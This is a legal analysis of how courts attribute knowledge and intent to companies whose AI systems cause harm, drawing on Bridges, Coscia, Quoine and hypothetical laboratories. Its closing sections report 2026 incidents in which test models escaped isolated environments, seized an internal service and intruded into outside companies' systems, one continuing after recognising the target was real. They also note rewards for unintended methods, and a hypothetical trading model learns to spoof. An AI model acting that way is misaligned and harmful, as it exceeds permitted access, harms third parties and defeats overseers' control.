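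Legislatures can avoid many of these difficulties by imposing a duty to inquire, which a body can breach regardless of what it knew or suspected. In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The leading case on applying this duty to an opaque system is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020).

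South Wales Police used NeoFace Watch software to scan faces in public places and compare them with watchlists. Edward Bridges challenged two of its deployments, in December 2017 and March 2018. He argued, among other things, that the force had never properly investigated whether the software misidentified women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others. The lower court rejected this, partly because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning put "the cart before the horse", since the public sector equality duty was meant to stop authorities from overlooking such information.

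The force relied on a review of 290 alerts by an officer, who had concluded that there was no bias. Of the 188 alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of the 102 alerts for women. This difference does not show which group was at greater risk, because the system deleted most of its data and nobody knew how many men and women it had scanned. If it scanned 84,000 women and 62,000 men, the 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men would mean a risk of 0.1% for a woman and 0.2% for a man. If it scanned 42,000 women and 124,000 men, the risks would be reversed.

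An employee of the supplier's group said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact composition was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that this was not enough to rule out bias. The court did not decide who was right. It accepted that the supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but held that this did not release the police from their own duty. Having officers check each match before acting on it was not sufficient either, because people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

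The court concluded that the police had not done all they reasonably could to fulfil the duty. It did not find that the software was biased, that the force knew or suspected bias, or that anyone had suffered discrimination. Bridges had not alleged discrimination by the software. His case shows that a deployer can break the law by failing to check for a possible defect, even if no one has shown that the defect exists.

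*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) explains that the case raised the question of who should have to test a government algorithm. This matters to claimants because they usually have no access to the software. But the equality duty applies to public functions, so a private company that uses similar software for its own purposes does not generally owe it. Even for a public authority, the duty "does not require the impossible", but only reasonable steps to find out.

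### Four laboratories

Suppose four AI laboratories each release a chatbot that gives advice about medicines. Each chatbot has the same defect, which makes it recommend dangerous doses in response to a particular combination of ordinary words. A statute makes it an offence to supply a product knowing that it has a dangerous defect, and nobody who approved the releases had actual knowledge of this one. Laboratories A and C have good reason to suspect the defect because they found it in an earlier version, and their managers think there is a 70% chance that it remains.

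| Laboratory | *Global-Tech* | Model Penal Code | English blind-eye knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspects the defect but has no adequate test | Not blind | Probably has knowledge | No |
| B never thought of testing | Not blind | No knowledge | No |
| C suspects the defect and cancels the test | Probably blind | Probably has knowledge | Probably yes |
| D finds the defect, but its decision-makers never see the result | Depends on what they suspected and avoided | Depends on how likely they thought the defect was | Depends on what they suspected and avoided |

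Laboratory A resembles Agule's driver. Its managers went ahead despite a serious suspicion, which may well have been reckless, but they did not choose to remain ignorant. They could still count as having knowledge under the Code's rule, which applies whether or not they could have found out. This is a good reason to prefer the *Global-Tech* test for models that nobody can yet examine properly.

Laboratory B is not wilfully blind under any of these tests, even if its failure to think of testing was inexcusable. It could be liable in negligence, or under a rule that accepts constructive knowledge. If it were a public authority and the suspected problem were racial bias, it could also have breached the equality duty.

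The case against **laboratory C** depends on why it cancelled the test. An executive who writes that she would rather not have the result on file is wilfully blind. If she cancelled a six-month test because patients urgently needed the chatbot, a court might find her reckless at most. Cancelling it to save money is harder to classify. Most American courts ask whether the person meant to stay ignorant, whereas Sarch thinks it can be enough that she knew the decision would keep her ignorant.

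In **laboratory D**, the testers have actual knowledge. If the managers suspected the defect and told the testers not to send them bad results, the managers are wilfully blind. If the testers hid the result on their own initiative, the managers may be innocent, and the company's liability would depend on whether the law attributes the testers' knowledge to it. Sarch would allow that attribution where employees culpably kept others in the company ignorant.

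These answers can change as testing tools improve. Suppose a researcher publishes a method that can find the dangerous combination of words in a day. Laboratory A was not wilfully blind before the method was published, but if it now refuses to use the method and keeps supplying the chatbot, it will be in much the same position as laboratory C. A laboratory may still have a sound reason not to use an interpretability tool that raises so many false alarms that its results would not show whether a danger exists.

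A new method would not make laboratory B wilfully blind, because its managers still suspect nothing. But once most of the industry uses the method, a court will be less likely to believe that they never thought of testing, and more likely to find them negligent if it does believe them. Public authorities would also have to do more, since what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends partly on which tests are available. Better tools could also protect developers. If laboratory A ran a reliable test and found nothing, its managers would no longer be aware of a high probability of a defect, even if the test had missed one.

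## Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind, so courts determine what it knew from what the people who worked for it knew. Rules of attribution decide which people count, and these rules differ so much that the same facts can make a company guilty under one but not another.

In a variation on laboratory D, an engineer knows that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses when asked certain questions about medicines, but believes it is an internal prototype. A manager who has heard nothing about the defect approves the chatbot's release to the public. Neither suspects what the other knows, so nobody is wilfully blind. As before, a statute makes it an offence to supply a product knowing that it has a dangerous defect.

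In a variation, no single employee knows that the chatbot has a dangerous defect. The engineer knows that the chatbot confuses two medicines, but thinks they are two brands of the same drug. A staff pharmacist knows that an ordinary dose of the first would be a dangerous dose of the second, but doesn't know that the chatbot confuses them.

| Attribution rule | Does the company know if the engineer knows of the defect? | Does it know if the engineer and pharmacist each know half? |
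|---|---|---|
| US employer liability | Arguably yes | No |
| US collective knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| English identification rule | Usually no | No |
| UK senior-manager rule | No | No |
| Australian corporate-culture rule | Only with proof of a culture that led to the offence | Only with proof of a culture that led to the offence |

### American employer liability and collective knowledge

American federal law generally holds a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, however junior they are. In *New York Central* (1909), the Supreme Court extended this rule to crimes, as Mukherjee and Chang note in *Operational Agency* (2026). If the engineer had released the chatbot herself, knowing of the defect, the company would plainly be guilty.

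In the main example, one employee has the knowledge and another performs the act. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar situation in *Savannah River*, where a contractor had certified to the government that it had no conflict of interest. The employee who submitted the certificate did not know about the conflict. According to the law firm Venable, the court held that the contractor had the necessary knowledge because at least one employee knew facts that made the certificate false, whether or not that employee knew about the certificate.

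By that reasoning, the company knew of the defect through its engineer and supplied the chatbot through its manager. But the contractor's case arose under the False Claims Act, a civil statute against defrauding the government. A criminal court might require that the same person both knew of the defect and took part in the release.

The collective knowledge doctrine goes further by adding together facts known to different employees. The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). American banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, and a customer named McDonough repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once. The bank filed no reports, and a jury convicted it of 31 felonies. The trial judge had told the jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all".

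The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that large companies compartmentalize knowledge and should not escape liability just because no single employee understood the whole.

The bank might well have lost without this doctrine. A former teller testified that her head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury also could not convict merely by adding up what employees knew, because the offence required wilfulness. The jurors had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". A statute that required only knowledge, like the one in the chatbot example, would lack this safeguard.

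The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected collective knowledge under the False Claims Act in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). It threw out a $6.49 million verdict because the trial judge had instructed the jury on collective knowledge, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) reported. The court objected to proving a guilty state of mind by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", according to Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010).

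That objection is convincing in the pharmacist's case. Two people each hold a harmless fact, and the company's only fault is failing to combine the two facts. That may be negligent, but it is a strange kind of knowledge. According to an article on Mondaq (2011), the court did leave claimants another way to prove knowledge. If a company's structure prevented it from learning the truth, this may show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, both of which the False Claims Act treats as knowledge. A developer that kept its safety testers from contacting the people who approve releases could face the same argument.

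### Senior people in English law

English criminal law has traditionally used the identification rule, which attributes a state of mind to a company only if it belongs to someone senior enough to represent the company's "controlling mind and will". The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that in practice this means a few directors and senior managers.

The classic case is *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop charged full price for washing powder that the company had advertised at a discount, and the shop's manager had failed to notice. The House of Lords held that he was too junior to be identified with Tesco, so the company could blame him as "another person" and escape conviction. The engineer in the chatbot example is probably too junior as well.

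The Privy Council took a more flexible approach in *Meridian* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers had used their company's authority to buy a large stake in another business without telling the board. A statute required investors to disclose such a stake once they knew of it. Lord Hoffmann asked whose knowledge the statute was meant to cover, and decided it was that of the person with authority to buy the shares. Otherwise, a company could avoid its duty by not telling its board. A court that took the same approach to a product-safety statute might count the knowledge of the people in charge of testing, who could include the engineer.

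The identification rule makes small companies easier to convict than large ones, where many people share responsibility for decisions. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the rule for certain economic crimes. Since 26 December 2023, a company has been guilty of such a crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, even if the company has good compliance procedures. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) reports that section 250 of that Act extended this to all offences from 29 June 2026.

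Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their role, not their job title. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026 a significant expansion of corporate criminal liability*, the term is likely to cover people who play a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation. A later Mondaq article explains that prosecutors can still use the older identification rule, and that under the new rule they need not show that the organisation knew what the manager was doing.

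Prosecutors must still prove that a senior manager committed the offence. The manager who approved the chatbot did not commit it, because she didn't know about the defect. The engineer knew about the defect but did not approve the release, and is unlikely to be a senior manager. The reform therefore does little when knowledge is divided between employees, even though it now covers every crime. It would make a difference if the company's head of safety had known about the defect and let the release go ahead.

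In its 2022 options paper, the Law Commission accepted that a company should sometimes be guilty of collective negligence even if no individual was negligent, but it confined this principle to offences of negligence. That limit is sensible because several people's small lapses can together make a company careless, but their combined ignorance does not amount to knowledge.

### Corporate culture in Australia

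Under section 12.3 of Australia's federal *Criminal Code*, a court can attribute a mental element to a company without finding a guilty individual if the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach. The Code defines corporate culture as an "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or in the relevant part of it.

In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the law professor Elise Bant credits the rule with changing how Australian companies approach compliance, but thinks it has largely failed as a way to establish liability after the event. It is unclear what evidence would prove a company's culture, and even a thoroughly bad culture may not show whether the company knew or intended something in particular.

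If the developer cut the bonuses of engineers who delayed a release, that could help show that it tolerated dangerous products, but it would be very weak evidence that the company knew this chatbot recommended dangerous doses. The Law Commission considered a corporate-culture rule for England and Wales and rejected it.

### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

These rules are easiest to apply when a person made the decision. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered 13 cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at night while nobody was watching.

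Quoine ran a trading platform and placed about 98% of its market-making orders, which gave other users someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that generated these orders, so the orders gradually ran out. Six days later, the platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

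The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program had set a price of about 10 bitcoin per ether when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party makes a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other actually knows about the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party had only constructive knowledge of the mistake but acted unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine and at what time.

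The majority looked to the knowledge of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director who had written almost all of the software. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place, so if a programmer learned of a mistake later and left the program running to exploit it, that knowledge would count against him. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept such a price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He did not need to have foreseen the exact mistake.

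The evidence showed that Boonen was not. He had included a price of 10 so that the program could keep working when there were too few orders on the platform, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely. To know of the buyers' mistake, he would have had to foresee what the majority called "a perfect storm of events". The majority also held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the platform would operate, not about the contract's terms. That finding alone might have defeated the main defence. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract.

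Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. B2C2 had largely answered that question at 6.15 the next morning, when it e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy, because a programmer would have to foresee the particular trades or believe that every trade at that price must be a mistake. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority had rejected a similar argument from Quoine as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without a human check.

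Lord Mance's approach is attractive in contract law, where a court can reverse a trade. It would be a poor basis for punishment, because a criminal court needs to establish what somebody actually knew, and his approach relies on what B2C2 would have known if somebody had been watching.

### Why a learned model is harder

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which it said always produce the same output from the same input and do only what their programmers told them to do. A trained model can have the first property without the second. The credit-scoring model mentioned earlier always returns the same score for the same input, but nobody wrote the rule that produces it.

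Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model to maximise profit, and the model had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever orders ran out. Nobody could explain that price the way Boonen explained his choice of 10 to Quoine's lawyers. A court could ask why the developers chose particular training data or set no upper limit on prices, but those decisions are much further from the trade and may have involved hundreds of people at several firms. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

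The later part of the majority's time period is more useful for these models, because developers learn much of what they know about a model after training it. Simulations might have shown B2C2 that most of the model's profits came from other traders' obvious errors. If B2C2 then deployed the model to collect those profits, it would have known the type of mistake involved, which is all that the majority required. A court would then examine the knowledge of whoever saw the simulations and approved the model's use, who might not have written any of its code.

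### Systems intentionality

Bant argues, in a theory she calls "systems intentionality", that a company thinks by means of its systems, policies and practices. A court can therefore read the company's state of mind directly from them, without having to find a programmer, or any other individual, who had the necessary state of mind. The court would look at how the company really operates, which may be very different from its written policies.

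She compares a company's system to a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to make a cake, and must know that a cake needs ingredients such as flour and eggs. If the cook keeps producing pancakes and starts selling them, they intend to make pancakes, whatever the recipe is called. The same is true if the cook uses a programmable food processor.

Under the theory, a company that runs a system intends the conduct the system carries out. If the system is apt to produce a particular result and usually does, a court may find that the company intended the result too. The company also knows whatever it must know for the system to work. It is reckless if it unreasonably continues despite an obvious risk, or despite repeated harm it does nothing to correct.

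Bant applies this to AMP, an Australian financial group that charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice between 2015 and 2019. She argues that AMP's software was deducting fees exactly as designed, though executives of large Australian banks had explained similar charges as administrative errors. AMP must have known that its customers would die, but it had no effective way of stopping the charges when they did. AMP carried on after being told of the problem, and Bant considers the inference that it then intended to take the money "irresistible".

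The theory handles divided knowledge better than adding up what employees know, an approach that Justice Edelman criticised in the Australian case *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016). In the chatbot example, a court would examine how the developer approves releases. If nothing in the process brings test results to the manager, and the developer has released dangerous versions before, the developer may well be reckless. If the process normally works but one report went missing, Bant would accept this as a genuine error.

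Bant argues that "systems" can be proved in court, despite the objection that they are too vague, because Australian judges already identify them from sales scripts, staff training, pay incentives and complaint records, including in the litigation that later reached the High Court as *Productivity Partners v ACCC*. Strict liability would be simpler still, but she argues it does not condemn deliberate wrongdoing strongly enough. Australian courts also tend to consider a company's state of mind when they set penalties, even for breaches that require no mental element.

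A more serious problem is that the theory can treat an oversight as an intention. Before anyone alerted AMP, it might have decided not to check its charges, or nobody there might have thought of it. The system would look the same in both cases. Bant suggests that having no effective audit arguably shows a deliberate choice not to care, but sometimes nobody has made a choice. Her argument is much stronger after the warning, although by then somebody at AMP knew of the problem and a conventional rule might be enough. The outcome also depends on how widely a court defines the system, because the fee software looks much less incriminating if the court considers it apart from the missing audit.

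The recipe analogy is weaker for opaque models because a developer cannot read a trained model the way a cook reads a recipe. In the investor example, the company must have known that it was using an AI system to persuade investors and that nobody was checking the messages. That may be enough for recklessness, but it does not show that the company knew the system had learned to lie, at least until the false statements became so frequent that the company could hardly have missed them.

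### A warning that nobody reads

Suppose a developer runs a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, alongside its chatbot. The classifier marks one user's conversation as planning for violence and logs the result. No employee sees the log or the conversation, and the user later attacks someone. The question is whether the classification itself can be the company's knowledge. The Tumbler Ridge case, covered under aiding and abetting, also involves an account that a developer had flagged before an attack.

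In the Law Commission's view, only a person's knowledge counts, so information about a user that is held only in an AI model cannot count as the company's knowledge. The American doctrine of collective knowledge leads to the same answer when no employee knows anything about the user, because it adds up what employees know.

The best argument for the opposite view comes from ordinary business records. A bank would sound absurd if it claimed not to know a customer's balance because no employee had looked it up. Samir Chopra and Laurence White developed a similar idea in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which would treat a program as a legal agent of the company that operates it, in some ways like an employee. The company could then know a fact if the program had acquired it reliably, had ready access to it and could use it in its work.

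The classifier's result might qualify, especially if the software automatically suspended the user's account. It would be odd for a company to ban someone for planning violence and then deny knowing about the plans. But Mukherjee and Chang point out that Chopra and White had in mind fairly predictable tools, such as shopping websites, that carry out human instructions with little deviation.

A classifier's result is also an estimate, not a record like a bank balance. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 involves real planning for violence, and that the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones, so any one flag would have less than a 1% chance of being correct.

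That is far below the "high probability" in the *Model Penal Code*. Even an employee who saw the flag would not know from it alone that the user was planning an attack. If the rate of false flags fell to 0.001%, there would be only about 100 of them, and a flag would be correct almost half the time. The employee would then have a much stronger reason to open the conversation, which might show whether the user was planning an attack.

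Mukherjee and Chang's own proposal, "operational agency", uses an AI system's behaviour as evidence about people. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. It would then work out how developers, deployers, users and AI systems contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among the people and companies, without making the AI system a legal person.

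On this approach, the classifier is evidence that the developer foresaw conversations about violence, since the developer built it to detect them. A log that nobody is assigned to read is evidence of poor care. Such evidence is more useful than arguing about whether the software "knew". Courts would still need to treat the proxies cautiously, because a goal that a model learned by itself may be weak evidence of what its developers wanted. A court that took that goal as proof of their intent would in effect be convicting them for the model's state of mind.

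The case for attributing knowledge to the developer is weaker still when the information exists only inside the chatbot. For example, a pattern of internal activity might appear whenever users discuss violence and influence the chatbot's replies, even though no one has built a tool to detect it. If this counted as the developer's knowledge, the developer would seem to know everything its model had picked up in training, which is as implausible as saying that a university knows everything in its library because it owns the books.

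A court should find out why nobody read the flag. If the company received thousands of flags a day and its reviewers started with the most serious, they may not have reached this one. If managers told staff never to open the log, the managers might be wilfully blind, provided they suspected something more specific than that some users plan violence. Where constructive knowledge is enough, an unread flag could count against the company just as an unopened complaint could.

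## Intent when the harmful act was designed and when it was learned

Some conduct is lawful unless done with a particular intent. Traders often cancel orders, but in US futures markets a trader who places an order intending to cancel it commits the crime of spoofing. If someone wrote a program to do this, its instructions can help prove that intent, but a model that learned the same behaviour may contain no such instructions.

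### Direct and oblique intent

A person has direct intent if they act in order to bring about a result, even an unlikely one. A sniper who fires from so far away that a hit is improbable still intends to kill. Direct intent also covers the steps a person takes towards a further goal. In *R v Smith* (1960), an English court upheld the conviction of a man who had offered a mayor a bribe to expose corruption. His motive was no defence, because corrupting the mayor was his chosen means.

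Oblique intent concerns side effects that a person may not want but knows are virtually certain. Someone who blows up an aircraft to collect insurance money may hope that the passengers survive. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), an English jury may still find that the bomber intended to kill them, if their deaths were virtually certain and the bomber knew it. The *Model Penal Code* classes this state of mind as knowledge, so in states that follow the Code it is not enough for an offence that requires purpose.

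### Innocent agents

Suppose a poisoner tampers with a medicine and a nurse unknowingly gives it to a patient. Under the innocent-agent rule, the law treats the poisoner as the killer and the nurse as an instrument. A US federal statute similarly treats anyone who wilfully causes another person to do a criminal act as having done it themselves. A computer program is not a person, so it is not strictly an innocent agent, but a criminal who uses a program is in the same position as the poisoner.

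The rule attributes the nurse's act to someone who already had a guilty mind, but it cannot supply that guilty mind. If a company runs a model for a lawful purpose and the model does something harmful, treating the model's act as the company's own does not show that anyone at the company intended it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers the reverse arrangement, in which the unwitting instruments are human. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people through online job platforms. An agent with a lawful goal might pursue it by criminal means and pay a courier to carry out one step. The courier knows nothing of the plan, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the agent has no mind that the law recognises. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would punish people who knowingly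 bypass an agent's safeguards. Strict liability seems harsh on a courier who had no way of knowing the rest of the plan.

### The program that Coscia commissioned

The leading case on intent and trading software is *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 2011, Coscia used two programs he had commissioned to trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

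In one cycle, Coscia's software offered five copper contracts for sale just above the market price and then placed much larger buy orders at rising prices. The apparent demand pushed the price up, and he sold his five contracts. The software then did the reverse, offering 184 contracts at falling prices so that he could buy five at a lower price. It cancelled the large orders, and the cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million, an average of tens of dollars per cycle.

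The statute defines spoofing as placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone trades against it. Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were open. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. A high cancellation rate alone could not prove his intent, because the prosecution had to show that he already meant to cancel each order when he placed it.

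The design of the software provided much of the proof. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had been filled. It also cancelled them if another trader began to fill them, although someone placing a genuine order wants it to be filled. The small orders had no such conditions. Coscia was asked about this difference before the trial and replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

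Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The trading records matched this description. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The appeals court held that a jury could infer his intent from this evidence together, and it upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

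The court distinguished Coscia's orders from lawful ones that software may also cancel automatically. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is canceled unless it is filled completely at once, but the trader who places it hopes it will be filled.

Coscia had decided in advance how the software would treat his 450,000 or so large orders, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he thought about each one separately. The programmer in *Quoine* had similarly decided in advance what his program would do when orders ran out. The software's complexity and speed did not help Coscia, because his purpose was written into its rules.

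### The programmer who sold the tool

Proving the programmer's intent can be much harder. Jitesh Thakkar, the founder of Edge Financial Technologies, supplied customised software to Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it for spoofing. Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*.

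Before the case ended, the law firm Perkins Coie reported that Thakkar had never met Sarao in person, and that he and his company received $24,000 for the software and no share of Sarao's profits. According to Thakkar, Sarao had said only that he wanted to keep his orders at the back of the queue. Orders there are less likely to be filled, which suits a spoofer, but a programmer might build the feature without asking why a customer wanted it.

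The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury then split 10–2 in favour of acquitting him on the other counts. The government abandoned the case in April 2019 (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019). Rosen (2020) reported an agreement to dismiss the civil claims against Thakkar, under which his company would accept an injunction and pay $72,600.

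The spoofing counts depended on whether Thakkar knew what Sarao would do with the software, which is a question of accessory liability. A feature that shows a customer's purpose may not show the programmer's, unless the programmer knew why the customer wanted it. Even then, prosecutors may not bring charges. They did not charge Park, although he had heard Coscia talk about decoys.

### A trading model that learns to spoof

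Suppose a bank trains a model to trade copper futures with the sole objective of maximising profit within a risk limit. The model tries many patterns of orders during training, which reinforces those that make money. It learns to place large orders, cancel them within milliseconds and profit from small ones. Its trading records look exactly like Coscia's, but nobody wrote a cancellation rule or asked for a decoy.

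If the bank did not foresee this, it probably did not commit spoofing. It may have been careless or even reckless, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator for these markets, has said in guidance since 2013 that reckless trading is not enough. Bathaee's earlier example of a profit-seeking trading program raises the same difficulty. Four kinds of evidence might still help a prosecutor.

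The objective a firm gives its model is usually the weakest evidence of intent. Nearly every trading firm wants to make as much money as it can, and most pursue that goal without deceiving anyone. An instruction to maximise profit is more incriminating if managers had been told that an honest strategy could not reach the target they set.

**The reward**, which is the score that training teaches a model to increase, can be much more specific. Suppose the bank's engineers used this formula:

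*reward = profit − λ × F*

Here *F* is the number of contracts filled through large orders, and λ is the size of the penalty for each one. If λ is zero, the formula shows only that the bank wanted a profit. If λ is high, training will push the model to avoid having its large orders filled, which is what Coscia's cancellation rules did. The engineers might say they were worried about holding too many contracts. But a penalty for that purpose would normally depend on how many contracts the bank held, whatever the size of the orders used to buy them, so a court would want to know why they penalised fills on large orders in particular.

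Training data can also be ambiguous evidence of intent. Several years of records from an exchange will contain some spoofing, and a model may learn from it without anyone noticing. It would be much harder to explain why engineers had picked Coscia's trades for the model to imitate.

**Continued use after discovery** is likely to be the strongest evidence of intent. Suppose an analyst at the bank shows that the model's large orders are almost never filled, and that nearly all its profits come from the price movements those orders cause. The head of trading reads the analysis and leaves the model running. From then on, the deception is the known means of earning the profits for which the bank keeps the model, rather than a side effect that the head of trading tolerates. There is therefore a good argument that the head of trading directly intends it, just as the man in *Smith* intended to corrupt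 the mayor.

The defence would reply that knowing how a model makes money is different from having the purpose of cancelling any particular order. This argument is weak after *Coscia*, where a general plan was enough. A better defence would be that the analysis was inconclusive, since honest high-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders. In any case, the discovery cannot retroactively create intent for earlier trades, although it may support a claim to recover the profits.

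### Ashton's definitions

In 2022, the computer scientist Hal Ashton proposed definitions of intent for algorithms that learn their own behaviour. His definitions draw mainly on English criminal law and do not assume that an algorithm deserves blame or punishment.

| Type of intent | What it requires | Possible example in trading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The algorithm had alternatives, can detect the result, estimates that its action could cause it, and aims at it | Making a profit |
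| Means-end | The result is a necessary step towards something the algorithm directly intends | Misleading other traders, if the profit depends on it |
| Oblique | The result is an almost certain side effect of the action, or of achieving its aim, and is not something the algorithm is trying to prevent | Losses to those traders |
| Ulterior | The algorithm is already committed to acting with intent later if certain conditions arise | Spoofing only when few other orders are open |

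The exception for results that the algorithm is trying to prevent applies to a robot surgeon that performs a very dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The patient's death may be almost certain, but the robot is trying to prevent it.

The aim is the hardest element to test. Ashton suggests asking whether the algorithm would have acted differently if its action could not have produced the result. For spoofing, an engineer could put the model in a simulated market where it cannot cancel orders and see whether it still places the large orders. This test seems too broad, because an honest trader also needs to cancel orders when prices change and would place fewer orders if cancelling were impossible.

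A better experiment would hide the large orders from other traders. A trader who wants a large order filled may be happy to hide its size, but a decoy only works if others can see it. If the model stopped placing large orders once they were hidden, that would be good evidence that it was using them to influence other traders.

Some models fit the definitions poorly because they have learned which actions earn rewards without learning to predict the effects of those actions. Ashton also assumes, for simplicity, that the same person creates, owns and uses the algorithm.

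Even a perfect test would identify only the model's intent. Ashton leaves open whether the person behind the model is liable, and points out that accessory liability does not cover that person, since an algorithm cannot commit the crime they would be assisting. The definitions are more useful for prevention. A bank could test a model for spoofing before using it, and a regulator could order the bank to withdraw a model that failed. Once the bank had seen a failed test, evidence about the model would also be evidence of what people at the bank knew.

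### The computer intrusions of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for material that would help them with cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI had meant to keep the models in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities, but they found a way onto the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI called the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of attempts to solve the exercises.

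OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that models had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, introduced new protections and resumed the tests on 7 July. From 8 July, models used a different weakness to reach the internet. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the intrusion two days later.

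The company also found that some training runs had rewarded models for using unintended methods, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These rewards may help explain the models' behavior, but an accidental reward is not evidence that anyone wanted the result.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the exercises had left a connection open, which neither company had noticed. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped when it realised this.

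Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident and revised that view, concluding that the models had shown "recklessness" and "biased reasoning" about whether their surroundings were real. It also regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

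Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of Claude Mythos 5's most worrying incident with clearer evidence that the target was real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Like Ashton's test, this experiment examines what a model would do if the facts were different. It showed recklessness by the model, which is not the same as recklessness by anyone at Anthropic.

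### Who could have committed a computer-misuse offence?

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a person who knowingly did what these models did would have committed a crime. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses certain computers without authorisation and obtains information from them. In the UK, the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to access a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised.

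On the laboratories' own accounts, nobody met those requirements. The staff who ran the tests intended the models to break into practice targets, which the models had permission to attack. OpenAI's on-call staff knew of suspicious activity inside the research environment, but not of any intrusion at Hugging Face, which had not yet happened. They investigated the alert and misjudged it, which is different from deliberately avoiding the truth. Combining what different employees knew would not meet the requirements either, because no collection of warnings amounts to a purpose of entering another company's computers.

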